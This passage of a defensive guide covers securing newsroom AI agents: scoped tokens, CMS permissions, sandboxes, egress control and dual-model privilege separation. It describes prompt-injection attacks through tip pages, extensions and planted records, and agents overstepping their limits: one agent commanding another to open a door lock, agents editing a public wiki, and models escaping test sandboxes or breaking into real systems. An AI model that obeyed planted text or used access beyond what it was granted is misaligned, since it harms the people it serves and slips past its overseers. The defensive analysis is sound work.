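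The token's lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says services should issue short-lived tokens, and Arcade, a company that sells agent authorisation software, gives 15 minutes to an hour as typical. The program usually also holds a refresh token, which lets it get a new access token without asking the person to sign in again. A short lifetime therefore does little about a misled agent, because its program keeps renewing its access, and the newsroom still needs to set an end date on the account.

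The protocol also forbids a server to pass on the token it receives. If an agent calls a fact-checking tool that needs to read a story in the CMS, the tool must get its own token for the CMS instead of forwarding the agent's. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if the tool forwards the token, the CMS's log may show the wrong caller. It also warns that a token that works on both services lets the agent go straight to the CMS and skip any limits in the tool, and that an attacker who breaks into one service can use the tokens found there on the others.

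This rule doesn't remove the confused deputy problem. If the fact-checking tool's own token allows it to edit stories, an agent could still edit them through the tool. The tool has to check what each caller may do, and its own rights should be as narrow as the agent's.

### Who should be able to do what

The following table shows one way to divide rights over a news site. The editor is a person. The publishing service is a program with no AI model in it that puts an approved version on the site. It holds the right to publish so that no agent needs that right.

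| Right | Web-research agent | Drafting agent | Editor | Publishing service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read published text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read unpublished text | No | Own drafts and assigned stories | Yes | Approved versions only |
| Create a draft | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edit live text | No | No | By approving a new version | Replaces it with the approved version |
| Publish | No | No | By approving a version | Approved versions only |
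| Delete | No | No | To the trash only | No |
| Send alerts | No | No | If authorised for alerts | Approved wording only |
| Change users | No | No | No | No |

The web-research agent doesn't need a CMS account, because it can read published stories on the public site and send its notes to the news desk. Without access to unpublished text, it also can't leak any.

Editing live text has its own row because it gives an agent much more power than editing a draft. In WordPress, saving a change to a published post normally makes the change public at once. A drafting agent that spots an error in a live story should save a proposed correction as a new draft.

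Deletion and alerts have their own rows because they are harder to undo than publishing a wrong article. The right to change users belongs to an administrator, who should use a separate account for it. An agent with that right could give itself every other right in the table.

WordPress's Contributor role comes close to what the drafting agent needs. A Contributor can write and edit its own drafts but can't publish them, and it can't edit a story once someone else has published it. It can also delete its own drafts, but little would be lost if it did. The publishing service is harder to fit because Editor, the lowest standard role that can publish other people's stories, can also rewrite and delete them. A developer would need to write an ability that checks whether an editor has approved the exact version before publishing it, and make that the only ability the service can call.

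With these rights, a hostile tip page about the flood could still mislead the research agent, and the drafting agent could copy a false death toll from the research notes into a draft. The attack would produce a false draft instead of a false live story, and the editor who signs off the story would have to catch the error.

### How narrow permissions become broad

A newsroom's permissions can drift from this table without anyone deciding to change them. One cause is the adapter's default server, which gives agents only three tools, for listing the available abilities, describing one and executing one. According to *Default MCP Server*, a page of the adapter's documentation, the execute tool can run any public ability, and the user needs only the "read" right to call it. The ability's own permission check still applies, so the tool doesn't let a Contributor publish.

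The problem comes from controls outside WordPress. Many AI programs ask a person to approve a tool once and then save the answer. If a producer approves "execute" so that an agent can look up a page, the same approval may cover deleting one. A monitor that records only tool names would also show the two actions identically. A developer can avoid this by setting up a custom server that offers each chosen ability as a separate tool.

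An agent's access can grow over time. If a drafting agent whose token only allows it to create drafts tries to publish, the server refuses and names the missing scope. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, the agent's program should then normally request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one, and the user sees a request for approval. This keeps the agent from losing rights it still needs, but nothing in the process removes the new right when the task is over, so after several such requests the token may cover much of the CMS.

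A program may also start with too much access. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the program requests everything on the server's advertised list. That list should be short, but the protocol's guidance describes including every possible scope as a common mistake. For a newsroom, the simplest remedy is to configure the service that issues tokens so that it never gives an agent's account the scopes for publishing, deleting or sending alerts, even if a tired producer clicks "approve".

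When agents work together, one can also use another's rights. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, showed this with a search agent and an agent that controlled a door lock. The search agent had no access to the lock but could message the lock agent. When a user ran a search, the search agent asked the lock agent to open the front door, and it did. The attack worked both when the search agent had malicious built-in instructions and when an honest search agent read planted text.

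An agent's effective rights are its own plus those of every agent that will act on its messages, directly or through others. In the newsroom table, the research agent has no right to publish. But if the drafting agent acts on its notes, and the publishing service accepts a message from the drafting agent saying that the editor has approved the text, content from a web page can reach the live site without any account exceeding its rights. The publishing service should check the CMS for an approval recorded by the editor's own account, and ignore messages from agents.

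### Rules that follow information between agents

Ji and colleagues also built SEAgent, a framework meant to stop such chains. It uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets central rules that users and programs can't change. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request. Nobody has a complete list of the needed actions in advance, so SEAgent relies on rules about where information has come from.

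It starts by labeling each tool according to what the tool acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute) and how sensitive the action is (low, moderate or high). Other labels record whether the tool's output is trusted and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases have simpler labels.

SEAgent graphs the flow of information as agents work. When an agent tries to use a tool, SEAgent checks the path leading to that tool against its rules. One rule blocks any path from unfiltered external material to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity. If a newsroom labelled web pages as unfiltered, saving drafts as low sensitivity and editing live articles as high sensitivity, an agent that had read a web page could save a draft but couldn't edit a live article. The block would hold even if the agent passed the job to another agent with more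 rights. Each check took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

The researchers tested SEAgent on two sets of simulated attacks. In AgentDojo, where agents handle tasks such as banking, travel and office work, 39.14 per cent of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. The rate was 0.82 per cent with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, and zero with SEAgent. In InjecAgent, attacks hidden in a tool's output succeeded between 7 and 46 per cent of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm. Attacks planted in a database the agent consulted succeeded between 50 and 80 per cent of the time. SEAgent stopped all of these attacks too.

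These zeros are more convincing than a zero from a filter for hostile text, because the rule blocks the path regardless of the page's wording, so rewriting the text doesn't help an attacker. But the result depends on correct labels, which the researchers produced with OpenAI's o1 model and then corrected by hand. The rule also blocks legitimate work that follows the same path.

On API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools and wrongly stopped 5.13 per cent of those that needed three or more, which was two tasks. IsolateGPT wrongly flagged up to 18.31 per cent. In a separate run with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the agent got 68.29 per cent of its tool calls right, against 72.97 per cent without the framework. A newsroom is likely to see more false alarms than this, because most of its work is reading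 outside material and then writing something.

In both false alarms, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. That would be a bad choice for a newsroom, since anyone can edit Wikipedia and the label would again allow what they write there to influence the agent's actions. Some of SEAgent's rules can also ask the user instead of blocking the action, and the user can then permanently allow the same pattern. This is hard to reconcile with mandatory control, and a newsroom would do well to remove that option.

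The evidence for the framework is weakest for groups of agents, where it would be most useful. Ji and colleagues showed it blocking the door-lock attack, but they had no large set of similar attacks to test it against. Their bigger trials, with teams of five and nine agents, measured speed and task completion without enforcing the security rules.

SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, and its design assumes that agents overstep only when hostile material prompts them to. The well-meant change to Monday's death toll is a counterexample. The edit involves only the newsroom's own stories, so the rule about outside material wouldn't apply, and only the limits on the agent's account could stop it.

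## Sandboxing the agent's browser, machine and network access

Limits on an agent's account don't help if the agent can also use a producer's login. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. If the browser that opens a stranger's tip page has no login cookie for the content management system (CMS) and no network route to it, a hostile page may still mislead the agent, but the agent can't change stories in the CMS.

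*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on attacks against agents and concludes that boundaries work better when the system's structure enforces them than when they exist only as instructions to the model. But people call anything from a fresh browser window to a laptop on another network a "sandbox", and these protect against very different things.

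### What the agent can still reach

The table runs roughly from the easiest sandbox to escape to the hardest, and assumes that nobody has added further restrictions.

| Sandbox | Cookies and credentials | Files | Internal addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | Logins made in that profile, plus any automatic office sign-in | Whatever the person can open, if the agent has a tool for opening files | Everything the computer can reach |
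| Logged-out session | None at first, then any login made during the session | As for a separate profile | Everything the computer can reach |
| Remote browser | Logins made there, including saved ones | Uploads and downloads | None, unless someone connects it to the office network |
| Container | Keys and cookies that someone puts inside | Its own, plus shared folders | Usually everything the host computer can reach |
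| Virtual machine | Keys and cookies that someone puts inside | Its own, plus shared folders | Usually everything the host computer can reach |
| Separate device | Logins made on it, plus any that an account syncs to it | Its own, plus network drives | Everything open to it on the network it joins |

Each browser profile has its own cookies, saved passwords and extensions, so an agent in a separate profile doesn't get the producer's CMS cookie. But some offices use staff members' computer logins to sign them in to internal sites automatically, so a new profile may get into the CMS without anyone typing a password.

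A logged-out session, such as a guest window, starts with no cookies and deletes new ones when it closes. This prevents a common problem with research profiles, where somebody logs in to the CMS once to check a headline and stays logged in for months. A guest window is safer than a private one, because Chrome can still fill in saved passwords in a private window. Agents that work as browser extensions are poorly suited to logged-out sessions. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reports that researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs found that Claude's Chrome extension stays logged in at all times and can reach the user's Google Drive, Slack and other accounts.

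A hosted agent's remote browser can't reach the producer's files or the office network. It can often still open the CMS login page, because many newsrooms put that page on the public internet so reporters can file from home. If somebody logs in through the remote browser, the service may save the session for later tasks.

A container separates a program from the rest of the computer but shares the core of the operating system with it, so a flaw in that core may let the program out. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, so a program must find a flaw in the simulation to escape. Some current models can find such flaws. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.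 In a newsroom, however, the more likely failure is that somebody gives the virtual machine access to a shared folder containing a file with a CMS key.

### Extensions that share the agent's browser

A browser sandbox also has to account for extensions, the small add-on programs that block advertisements or check grammar. In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published BragJack, an attack in which one extension took over AI features in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each product has a part in the browser that can see the screen and take actions, and a part on the maker's servers that sends it commands. The browser part accepts commands only from one trusted web page. An extension with two common permissions, to alter web pages and network traffic, could put its own code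 into that page and send commands as if it were the maker.

The extension could control the agent in Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, and in Comet it could also access files. In Chrome itself, it couldn't control the agent, but it could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. For a reporter with a confidential source, that may be worse than a false edit.

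These were demonstrations rather than real attacks, and they required the attacker's extension to be running in the browser already. Google had fixed the Chrome flaw in January and Microsoft fixed Edge in July, while the findings on the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account. Requiring an installed extension offers limited protection, because ad blockers need the same permission to alter pages and an update can turn a harmless extension into a malicious one. Checking permissions wouldn't always catch a malicious extension either. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, found by LayerX, that let any extension, even one with no special permissions, feed instructions to Claude. The agent's browser profile should therefore contain only the extensions the agent needs, and an administrator should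 stop people from adding more.

An agent on a separate computer also needs a separate AI account, because a shared account can let an attack cross from one machine to another. Gal Weizman, the researcher behind BragJack, found that a malicious extension could run code on a different machine if both machines were signed in to the same Claude account. The extension used Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude's desktop program. In an example from Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026), an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, and a malicious extension in the browser at home then reaches the laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design.

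### Egress control

The last column of the table doesn't improve steadily from top to bottom. A virtual machine on a producer's laptop is hard to escape, but by default it can usually open the same internal pages as the laptop. Some internal tools have no login because their makers assumed that anyone on the office network was allowed to be there. A remote browser hosted by a supplier may not be able to reach any of these internal pages or tools. A newsroom therefore has to restrict the agent's network access separately, whichever sandbox it picks.

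Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. In a strict version, the agent's machine has no direct route to the internet and sends every request to a proxy, an intermediary server that checks the destination against a list of allowed addresses. The proxy forwards requests to addresses on the list, and refuses and records all others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes requests to outside partners who test its models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It asks them to allow only one connection by default, to the service that runs the model, and to keep the keys for that service outside the sandbox.

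The agent that looks up river levels could work under nearly the same rule, with the environment agency's site as a second permitted address. An agent that watches breaking news can't, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. The newsroom can let it reach the public web but block the CMS and all internal addresses. This prevents the false edit but does little to prevent leaks. Data can leak even through a short list of approved sites, as the Trail of Bits test with Wikipedia showed, so an agent with open web access should hold nothing confidential.

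WordPress and similar systems normally put the editing screens on the same domain as the public site. Because web traffic is encrypted, a proxy generally sees which domain a request is going to but not which page, so it can't allow the front page and block the editing screens unless it decrypts the traffic. The newsroom can move editing to a separate domain, or have the web server block the agent's requests for the editing screens.

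### Refusing agents at the CMS

A CMS, or a gateway in front of it, can reject every connection that doesn't come from the office network or from a computer with a certificate installed by the newsroom. This blocks a remote browser even if someone has given it a valid password. The check has to apply to every request, not only at login, because an agent in a logged-in browser already has a valid cookie and skips the login page.

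An agent that runs in the producer's own browser is much harder to block, since its requests come from the right computer with the right certificate. In *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025), Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, said that AI browsers leave distinctive traces that a few lines of code on a web page can detect. He warned that attackers can use these traces to choose their targets, but a CMS could also use them to refuse service. This check would be useful but probably unreliable, because an extension in ordinary Chrome may leave fewer traces and any update can change them.

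Admitting one known browser is more reliable than trying to recognise all the unwanted ones. The newsroom could give staff a locked-down browser for editing, with no AI features or extra extensions, and install the certificate only in that browser. Reporters would have to switch windows to edit, which some would find mildly annoying.

### Barring the agent from named sites

If a newsroom allows an agent in the browser where people edit, it can at least block the agent from the CMS. Claude in Chrome lets administrators on Team and Enterprise plans set an allowlist and a blocklist of sites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and widening it over time. User permissions can't override the blocklist, according to Anthropic's permissions guide.

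The same lists cover the browser built into Claude's own program. If a user types a blocked address into that browser, the page still loads under a banner, but Claude's tools don't work on it. This is about right for a CMS, since the producer can keep editing but the agent can't. However, someone has to fill in the list, and Anthropic switches the extension on by default for Team plans, so a small newsroom could easily have the agent without having blocked its CMS.

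Other makers divide the controls differently. Chrome's general blocklist replaces the site with an error page, according to GAT Labs, which sells security tools for Google accounts. It can therefore block the CMS in a research profile, but not in a profile where staff need the CMS. Microsoft offers controls over whether Copilot can use page content in Edge, according to VPNCentral's *Agentic AI browsers open a new path for prompt injection*. OpenAI has retired its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and now tells administrators to help staff move to an approved one, so a newsroom policy written around Atlas is out of date.

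A site list inside an AI product is weaker than a network block because it works only when the software that holds the list handles the request. The navigation tool checks an address against the list before opening it, but if the agent can also run code, a script may contact the same address without using that tool. Claude has separate network settings for this reason. PromptArmor, a security company, lists one for the sandbox where Claude runs code. According to PromptArmor's log of product changes, administrators have had another since May 2026 for the addresses that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, may fetch when it processes search results. An administrator who blocks the CMS in one setting might reasonably assume that the agent can't reach it, although the other setting may still allow access.

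A network block covers every program on the machine, whichever tool the agent uses. But it also blocks the producer if they share a computer with the agent, and a rule on the office network stops working when someone takes the laptop home. Network blocks therefore suit machines that only agents use. For a browser that a person and an agent share, the fallback is the product's own site list.

### Why blocking certain requests doesn't make an agent read-only

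Some newsrooms may want an agent to read any site but write to none. Browsers communicate with servers over HTTP, and every HTTP request has a method. GET is for fetching a page, POST is usually for submitting a form or new text, and DELETE is for removing something from the server. A proxy that lets through only GET requests looks like a simple way to make an agent read-only.

A proxy that allows only GET requests can't guarantee that an agent won't change a site, because the effect of a request depends on the receiving server. RFC 9110, the standard that defines how HTTP requests work, classes GET as "safe", meaning that the sender isn't asking for a change. Site owners are supposed to respect this, but a proxy can't make them. The standard mentions editing software that puts a delete command in a page's address. In a CMS built that way, an agent could delete an article by following a link,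 and the proxy would record an ordinary page view.

The filter also blocks some harmless searches, since many sites use POST for them. It must decrypt traffic to see the method, and it still allows an agent to send data out in the address of a GET request. The distinction between reading and writing matters in practice. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to a public wiki in 2026, which OpenAI called a case of misalignment.

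Finer policies on individual requests can close some of these gaps. Within the newsroom's own CMS, a read-only account works better, because the server that determines what each request does also blocks that account from changing anything. The newsroom can't set such permissions on other people's sites, so it should keep the agent logged out there and accept that the agent could still edit a site that allows anonymous edits.

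### Testing the sandbox from inside

A gap in a sandbox can go unnoticed because the agent's ordinary work still runs smoothly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

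In its July report, Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The earliest case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found none until July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach at the time hadn't noticed either.

These models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and had been told to break into a target, so their conduct is weak evidence of how an agent that reads news sites would behave. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The configuration error is more relevant, because two companies that specialise in this kind of testing made it, and a newsroom with one overworked systems editor could do the same. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the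 target was reachable. An agent that can reach the CMS might also take that access as a sign that the CMS is part of its job.

Reading through the settings again would not necessarily have caught the error, since people who share a misunderstanding can read the same settings and agree. What shows whether a route is open is an attempt to use it from the place where the agent runs. A newsroom can do this with a short script that runs under the agent's own account, with the agent's own tools:

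1. Open a site that the agent is supposed to reach. This should work. If it doesn't, the network may simply be down, and the failures that follow would prove nothing.
2. Open the CMS login page, by name and by numeric address, and then a few internal addresses. All of these should fail.
3. If the agent has a list of approved sites, open a public site that isn't on it. This should fail too.
4. Look for shared folders, saved passwords, keys and cookies that nobody meant to put there.
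5. Check that the proxy recorded each refusal, since a missing entry may mean that the request took another route.

The test needs repeating after every change to the browser, the network or the agent's tools. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model itself try to escape under close supervision and without internet access. That's sensible for models instructed to carry out attacks, but probably excessive for an agent that looks up river levels, where running the script every morning would be enough.

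Anthropic also advises its partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If the statement is false, the model has a reason to doubt what it sees, and Claude repeatedly concluded that the real internet was a simulation. A newsroom's prompt should likewise forbid the agent to open the CMS rather than tell it that the CMS is unreachable.

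### Whether to ban AI browsers

Some security advisers would avoid most of this work by keeping agents out of staff browsers altogether. In December 2025 Gartner, a research and advisory company, advised heads of security to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". According to *Gartner*, a summary by the University of Hong Kong, the company reasoned that the risks may outweigh the benefits even after a careful assessment and strict policies. Its analysts also expected costly mistakes in purchasing systems and worried that staff would have agents complete their compulsory security training.

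Later tests have mostly supported the concern. At the Black Hat security conference in 2026, Zenity Labs made five AI browsers and assistants act against their users, including Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough to do this without the victim clicking anything, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. Journalists are exposed to such attacks because they have to read email from strangers.

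A ban would deprive reporters of agents that save them time on dull searches. The security newsletter reddogsecurity, in *Why CISOs Should Block AI Browsers Now (And What That Actually Means)*, accepts that a blanket ban could stifle useful experiments but would still block the browsers by default, with tightly controlled exceptions, until their makers can prove their defences and provide reliable logs. The more awkward objection is that people will use the browsers anyway. Barr expects staff to try them at home and bring the habit to work through personal devices and browser syncing. A reporter who edits from a personal laptop may then have the CMS and an unmanaged agent on the same machine, which is worse than having both on a computer that the newsroom controls.

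Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) objects that the ban treats only a symptom, since agents are already inside mainstream office tools. Gartner doesn't appear to have withdrawn its advice, but the objection has grown stronger. In 2025 an AI browser was typically a separate program that a company could refuse to install. Atlas has since gone, and Chrome and Edge, which most offices already use, have assistants built in, so blocking AI browsers now largely means switching features off. Blocking at the firewall can be too broad. OpenAI lists the addresses to block for ChatGPT's apps, but warns that this cuts off everyone, including people with company accounts.

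For a newsroom, the case for a ban is strongest in the browser where people edit and publish. A ban there would disrupt little work, because looking things up on the web rarely requires a CMS login. The case is weaker everywhere else. An approved research browser, with its own profile or preferably its own machine, gives reporters less reason to bring in one of their own, and a CMS that accepts only the editing browser would also block logins from a reporter's personal laptop.

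## Dividing the work between an agent that reads the web and a component that writes

Findings from a research browser with no route to the CMS still have to reach the people who need them. A reporter can copy a few notes by hand, but a newsroom that watches two hundred sites will want software to do it, and that software becomes a new path from the open web into editorial systems. The safest way to build the path is to split the job between two programs, one that reads web pages but can't write to the CMS, and another that writes to the CMS but never takes instructions from a web page.

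### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, an ordinary program with no AI in it. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller carries out actions and passes material between the two models.

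Suppose an editor asks for a summary of a reader's tip about the flood.

1. The controller sends the editor's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model returns an action, which is to fetch the latest tip and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the tip and stores it under that name. It doesn't show the text to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
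5. The controller inserts the tip's actual text into this request and sends it to the quarantined model. It stores the summary that comes back as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model returns an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the editor.

If the tip contains planted instructions to change yesterday's story, the quarantined model may follow them, but it can only return text. The privileged model, which can change the story, never receives the planted instructions.

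Willison lets the quarantined model answer the privileged model directly only if the controller has checked that the answer comes from a fixed list, such as a set of categories. For all other output, the privileged model sees only a variable name.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and more awkward to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also fails if an editor pastes a paragraph from the tip into a request, because the privileged model handles everything the editor types as trusted input.

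### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

The dual-model pattern fixes which actions run, but an attacker may still influence their details. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to get the address, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

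DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this by turning the plan into code. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language before the system opens any untrusted material. For the flood tip, the program might look like this:

```
tip = open_page(tip_link)
toll = ask_quarantined_model("How many deaths are reported?", tip, whole_number)
save_draft(title="Flood tip, unconfirmed", body=toll)
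```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. It marks `tip` as untrusted because it came from the web, and `toll` because it came from `tip`. The title is trusted because the privileged model wrote it from the editor's request. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. A newsroom could allow untrusted values in the body of a draft but, for a live article, refuse them or require an editor's approval.

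The split can also protect sources. Reading a page is easier than planning a task, so the quarantined model can be a small one running on the newsroom's own computer. The company that supplies the larger planning model then never receives the tips that the quarantined model reads.

However, somebody has to write the policies. *MetaPI* (2026) tested CaMeL in a configuration whose default policy allowed every tool call, so the only protection came from fixing the plan in advance. Planted text could still change Bob's address.

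Labels can also miss the influence data has on which action a plan takes. Suppose a plan sends one message if the tip mentions a dam and a different one if it doesn't. Neither message contains any text from the tip, but whoever wrote the tip decided which one went out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore concludes that labels that follow only the data aren't enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to cover such choices.

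A plan written in advance works badly when the task depends on what the agent finds. *Trident* (2026) tested this with 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, part of the plan depended on untrusted content, as when the agent must deal with whatever a caterer's email asks for. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but with GPT-4.1 it completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs.

Agents that work by looking at a screen have a similar difficulty, because the planner has to prepare for pages it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) partly solved this by having the planner write many fallback steps. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way on 109 computer tasks, and it solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

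### A form for a flood report

Monitoring a list of websites takes the same steps every time, so a developer can write the plan once and leave out the privileged model. A monitoring agent reads each page and fills in a form, ordinary code validates the form, and a separate service puts valid forms in a staging area that the public can't see.

For the flooded town, the form might have these four fields:

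| Field | Example | What the validator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The address of the town council's flood page | Any address that the agent's browser did not open during this task |
| Time of publication | 3 December, 14:05 | A missing or badly formed time, a time in the future, or one more than 48 hours old |
| Claim type | Casualty figure | Anything except casualty figure, road closure, evacuation order, official statement, correction or unclear |
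| Short summary | The council reports 12 deaths and two closed bridges. | More than 300 characters, links, formatting code or invisible characters |

The validator also rejects a form with a missing field or an extra one. If planted text leads the agent to add a field called "publish" with the value "yes", the whole form fails and the attempt goes into the log.

The four checks differ in strength. The validator can confirm the source address against the browser's record, so a misled agent can't attribute a false claim to a page it never opened. The validator can only test whether the time is plausible, because the page's owner can put any time on the page. Even so, a similar check on the event's date would have stopped the false Santa Barbara earthquake alert.

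Without the "unclear" option, an agent that must choose a type will guess. *SPA* (2026) describes another system with a quarantined model, which is likewise told to return an explicit failure value when it can't complete its task, provided the form includes such a value.

The validator should also limit how many forms it accepts from each site per hour. If it only checks each form separately, it may pass five hundred well-formed reports from one hostile site, which would crowd out the genuine ones. The newsroom may need to raise the limit for official sites during a disaster.

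The staging service uses an account that can only create staged items. The service numbers each item, records which agent sent it and labels it "unverified", and nothing in the form can change that label. The service contains no language model, so it stores the summary as text, whatever the summary contains.

### Why the summary stays untrusted

The validator limits the summary's length and format but can't limit its meaning, and 300 characters are more than enough for an instruction to another agent. The source address has the same weakness, because a site's owner chooses most of the characters in its addresses and can spell out a sentence there.

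*Trident* gives a way to measure how these fields differ from a fixed list. A field with *n* allowed values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so the six claim types carry about 2.6 bits. A signal that the form passed or failed carries one more. If a planning agent learned only these two things, an attacker could choose among at most 2^(2.6+1), or 12, courses of action. A 300-character summary using only lower-case letters and spaces can carry more than 1,400 bits, which is too many for this limit to constrain an attacker in practice.

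Trident's planner may read fixed-choice answers but never free text, and each answer uses up part of a budget set in advance. Reading these answers lets the planner adapt its plan far better than CaMeL can. Trident completed between 54 and 74 per cent of the same tasks under attack, depending on the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a similar restriction, in which a quarantined agent may pass on restricted types of data, such as whole numbers, but no free text.

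Free text becomes dangerous again when another agent reads it as part of a request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent notifications. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague on Slack, but a planted record contained instructions for agents to email the data to an outsider.

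The first two agents treated the record as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model received the whole instruction as its user's request and included an email to the outsider in its plan. A newsroom would make the same mistake if it pasted a staged summary into a drafting agent's instructions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending the instruction and the untrusted text through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with each agent protected separately, and never with separate channels. The last two figures differ little because few of the benchmark's attacks succeeded through this weakness, but the job-applicant example shows that one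 can.

### The OpenClaw experiment

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested how much of the protection comes from dividing the work and how much from using a form. They ran their experiment in March 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from a Microsoft challenge in which people wrote emails to make an assistant send an unauthorised message.

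In the divided version, a reader agent could read emails and store a summary but couldn't send anything. A second agent could send email but saw only the stored summary. In the structured version, the summary had to use fixed fields for the sender, subject, body and any action items. Cheng and Tsao tested each measure alone and then both together on the same 649 attacks.

| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
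|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form messages | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured messages | 0 | 0% |

Separating the agents provided nearly all the protection. With structured messages alone, the agent that read a hostile email still had the tool for sending email. Once the agents were separate, two attacks succeeded without structured messages and none with them. That difference is too small to show that structure adds protection, though it may.

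The first row shows 100 per cent because of how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks. They tried 22,899 different emails on a single agent running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, then tested the other setups with only the 649 (2.83 per cent) that worked. This is a sensible way to compare defences, because an attack that fails anyway can't show whether a defence works. But 14.18 per cent is therefore a share of the attacks that had already beaten this model, not an estimate of how many of all hostile pages would succeed against a newsroom.

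The selection may also make the defences look more effective than they are. A model's responses vary between runs, so some of the 649 emails probably succeeded by chance and would have failed on a second try even without a defence. Cheng and Tsao report no second run of the unprotected agent. Chance could explain part of the fall to 14.18 per cent, but it could hardly explain the fall to 0.31 per cent.

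The other 22,250 emails were never tested against the divided agents. Cheng and Tsao estimate that 0.009 per cent of the full set would succeed against two agents, assuming that every email that failed against one agent would also fail against two. That assumption is plausible but untested. The attackers also wrote their emails for a single agent, and nobody tried to write one that would still work after being summarised and passed on.

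The most worrying result for a newsroom is that planted content still got into 63.7 per cent of the summaries in the full setup. A validator looked for email addresses, pieces of tool commands and well-known attack phrases, but in this experiment it only recorded them. The second agent therefore often received planted content, but didn't act on it. A writer that is ordinary code, as in the flood form, can't act on such content. Blocking the attack phrases would be awkward for a newsroom, since a story about prompt injection might well quote them.

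Cheng and Tsao measure the benefit of separation, but they don't report how well the divided agents did their ordinary work, so the experiment doesn't show whether separation made them worse at it.

### Attackers who adapt

CaMeL and similar systems are out-of-band defences, which enforce their rules outside the model, in code that decides which actions may go ahead. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers have tested these systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks. Such tests can mislead, as Nasr and colleagues showed for filters and other defences that rely on a model's judgement.

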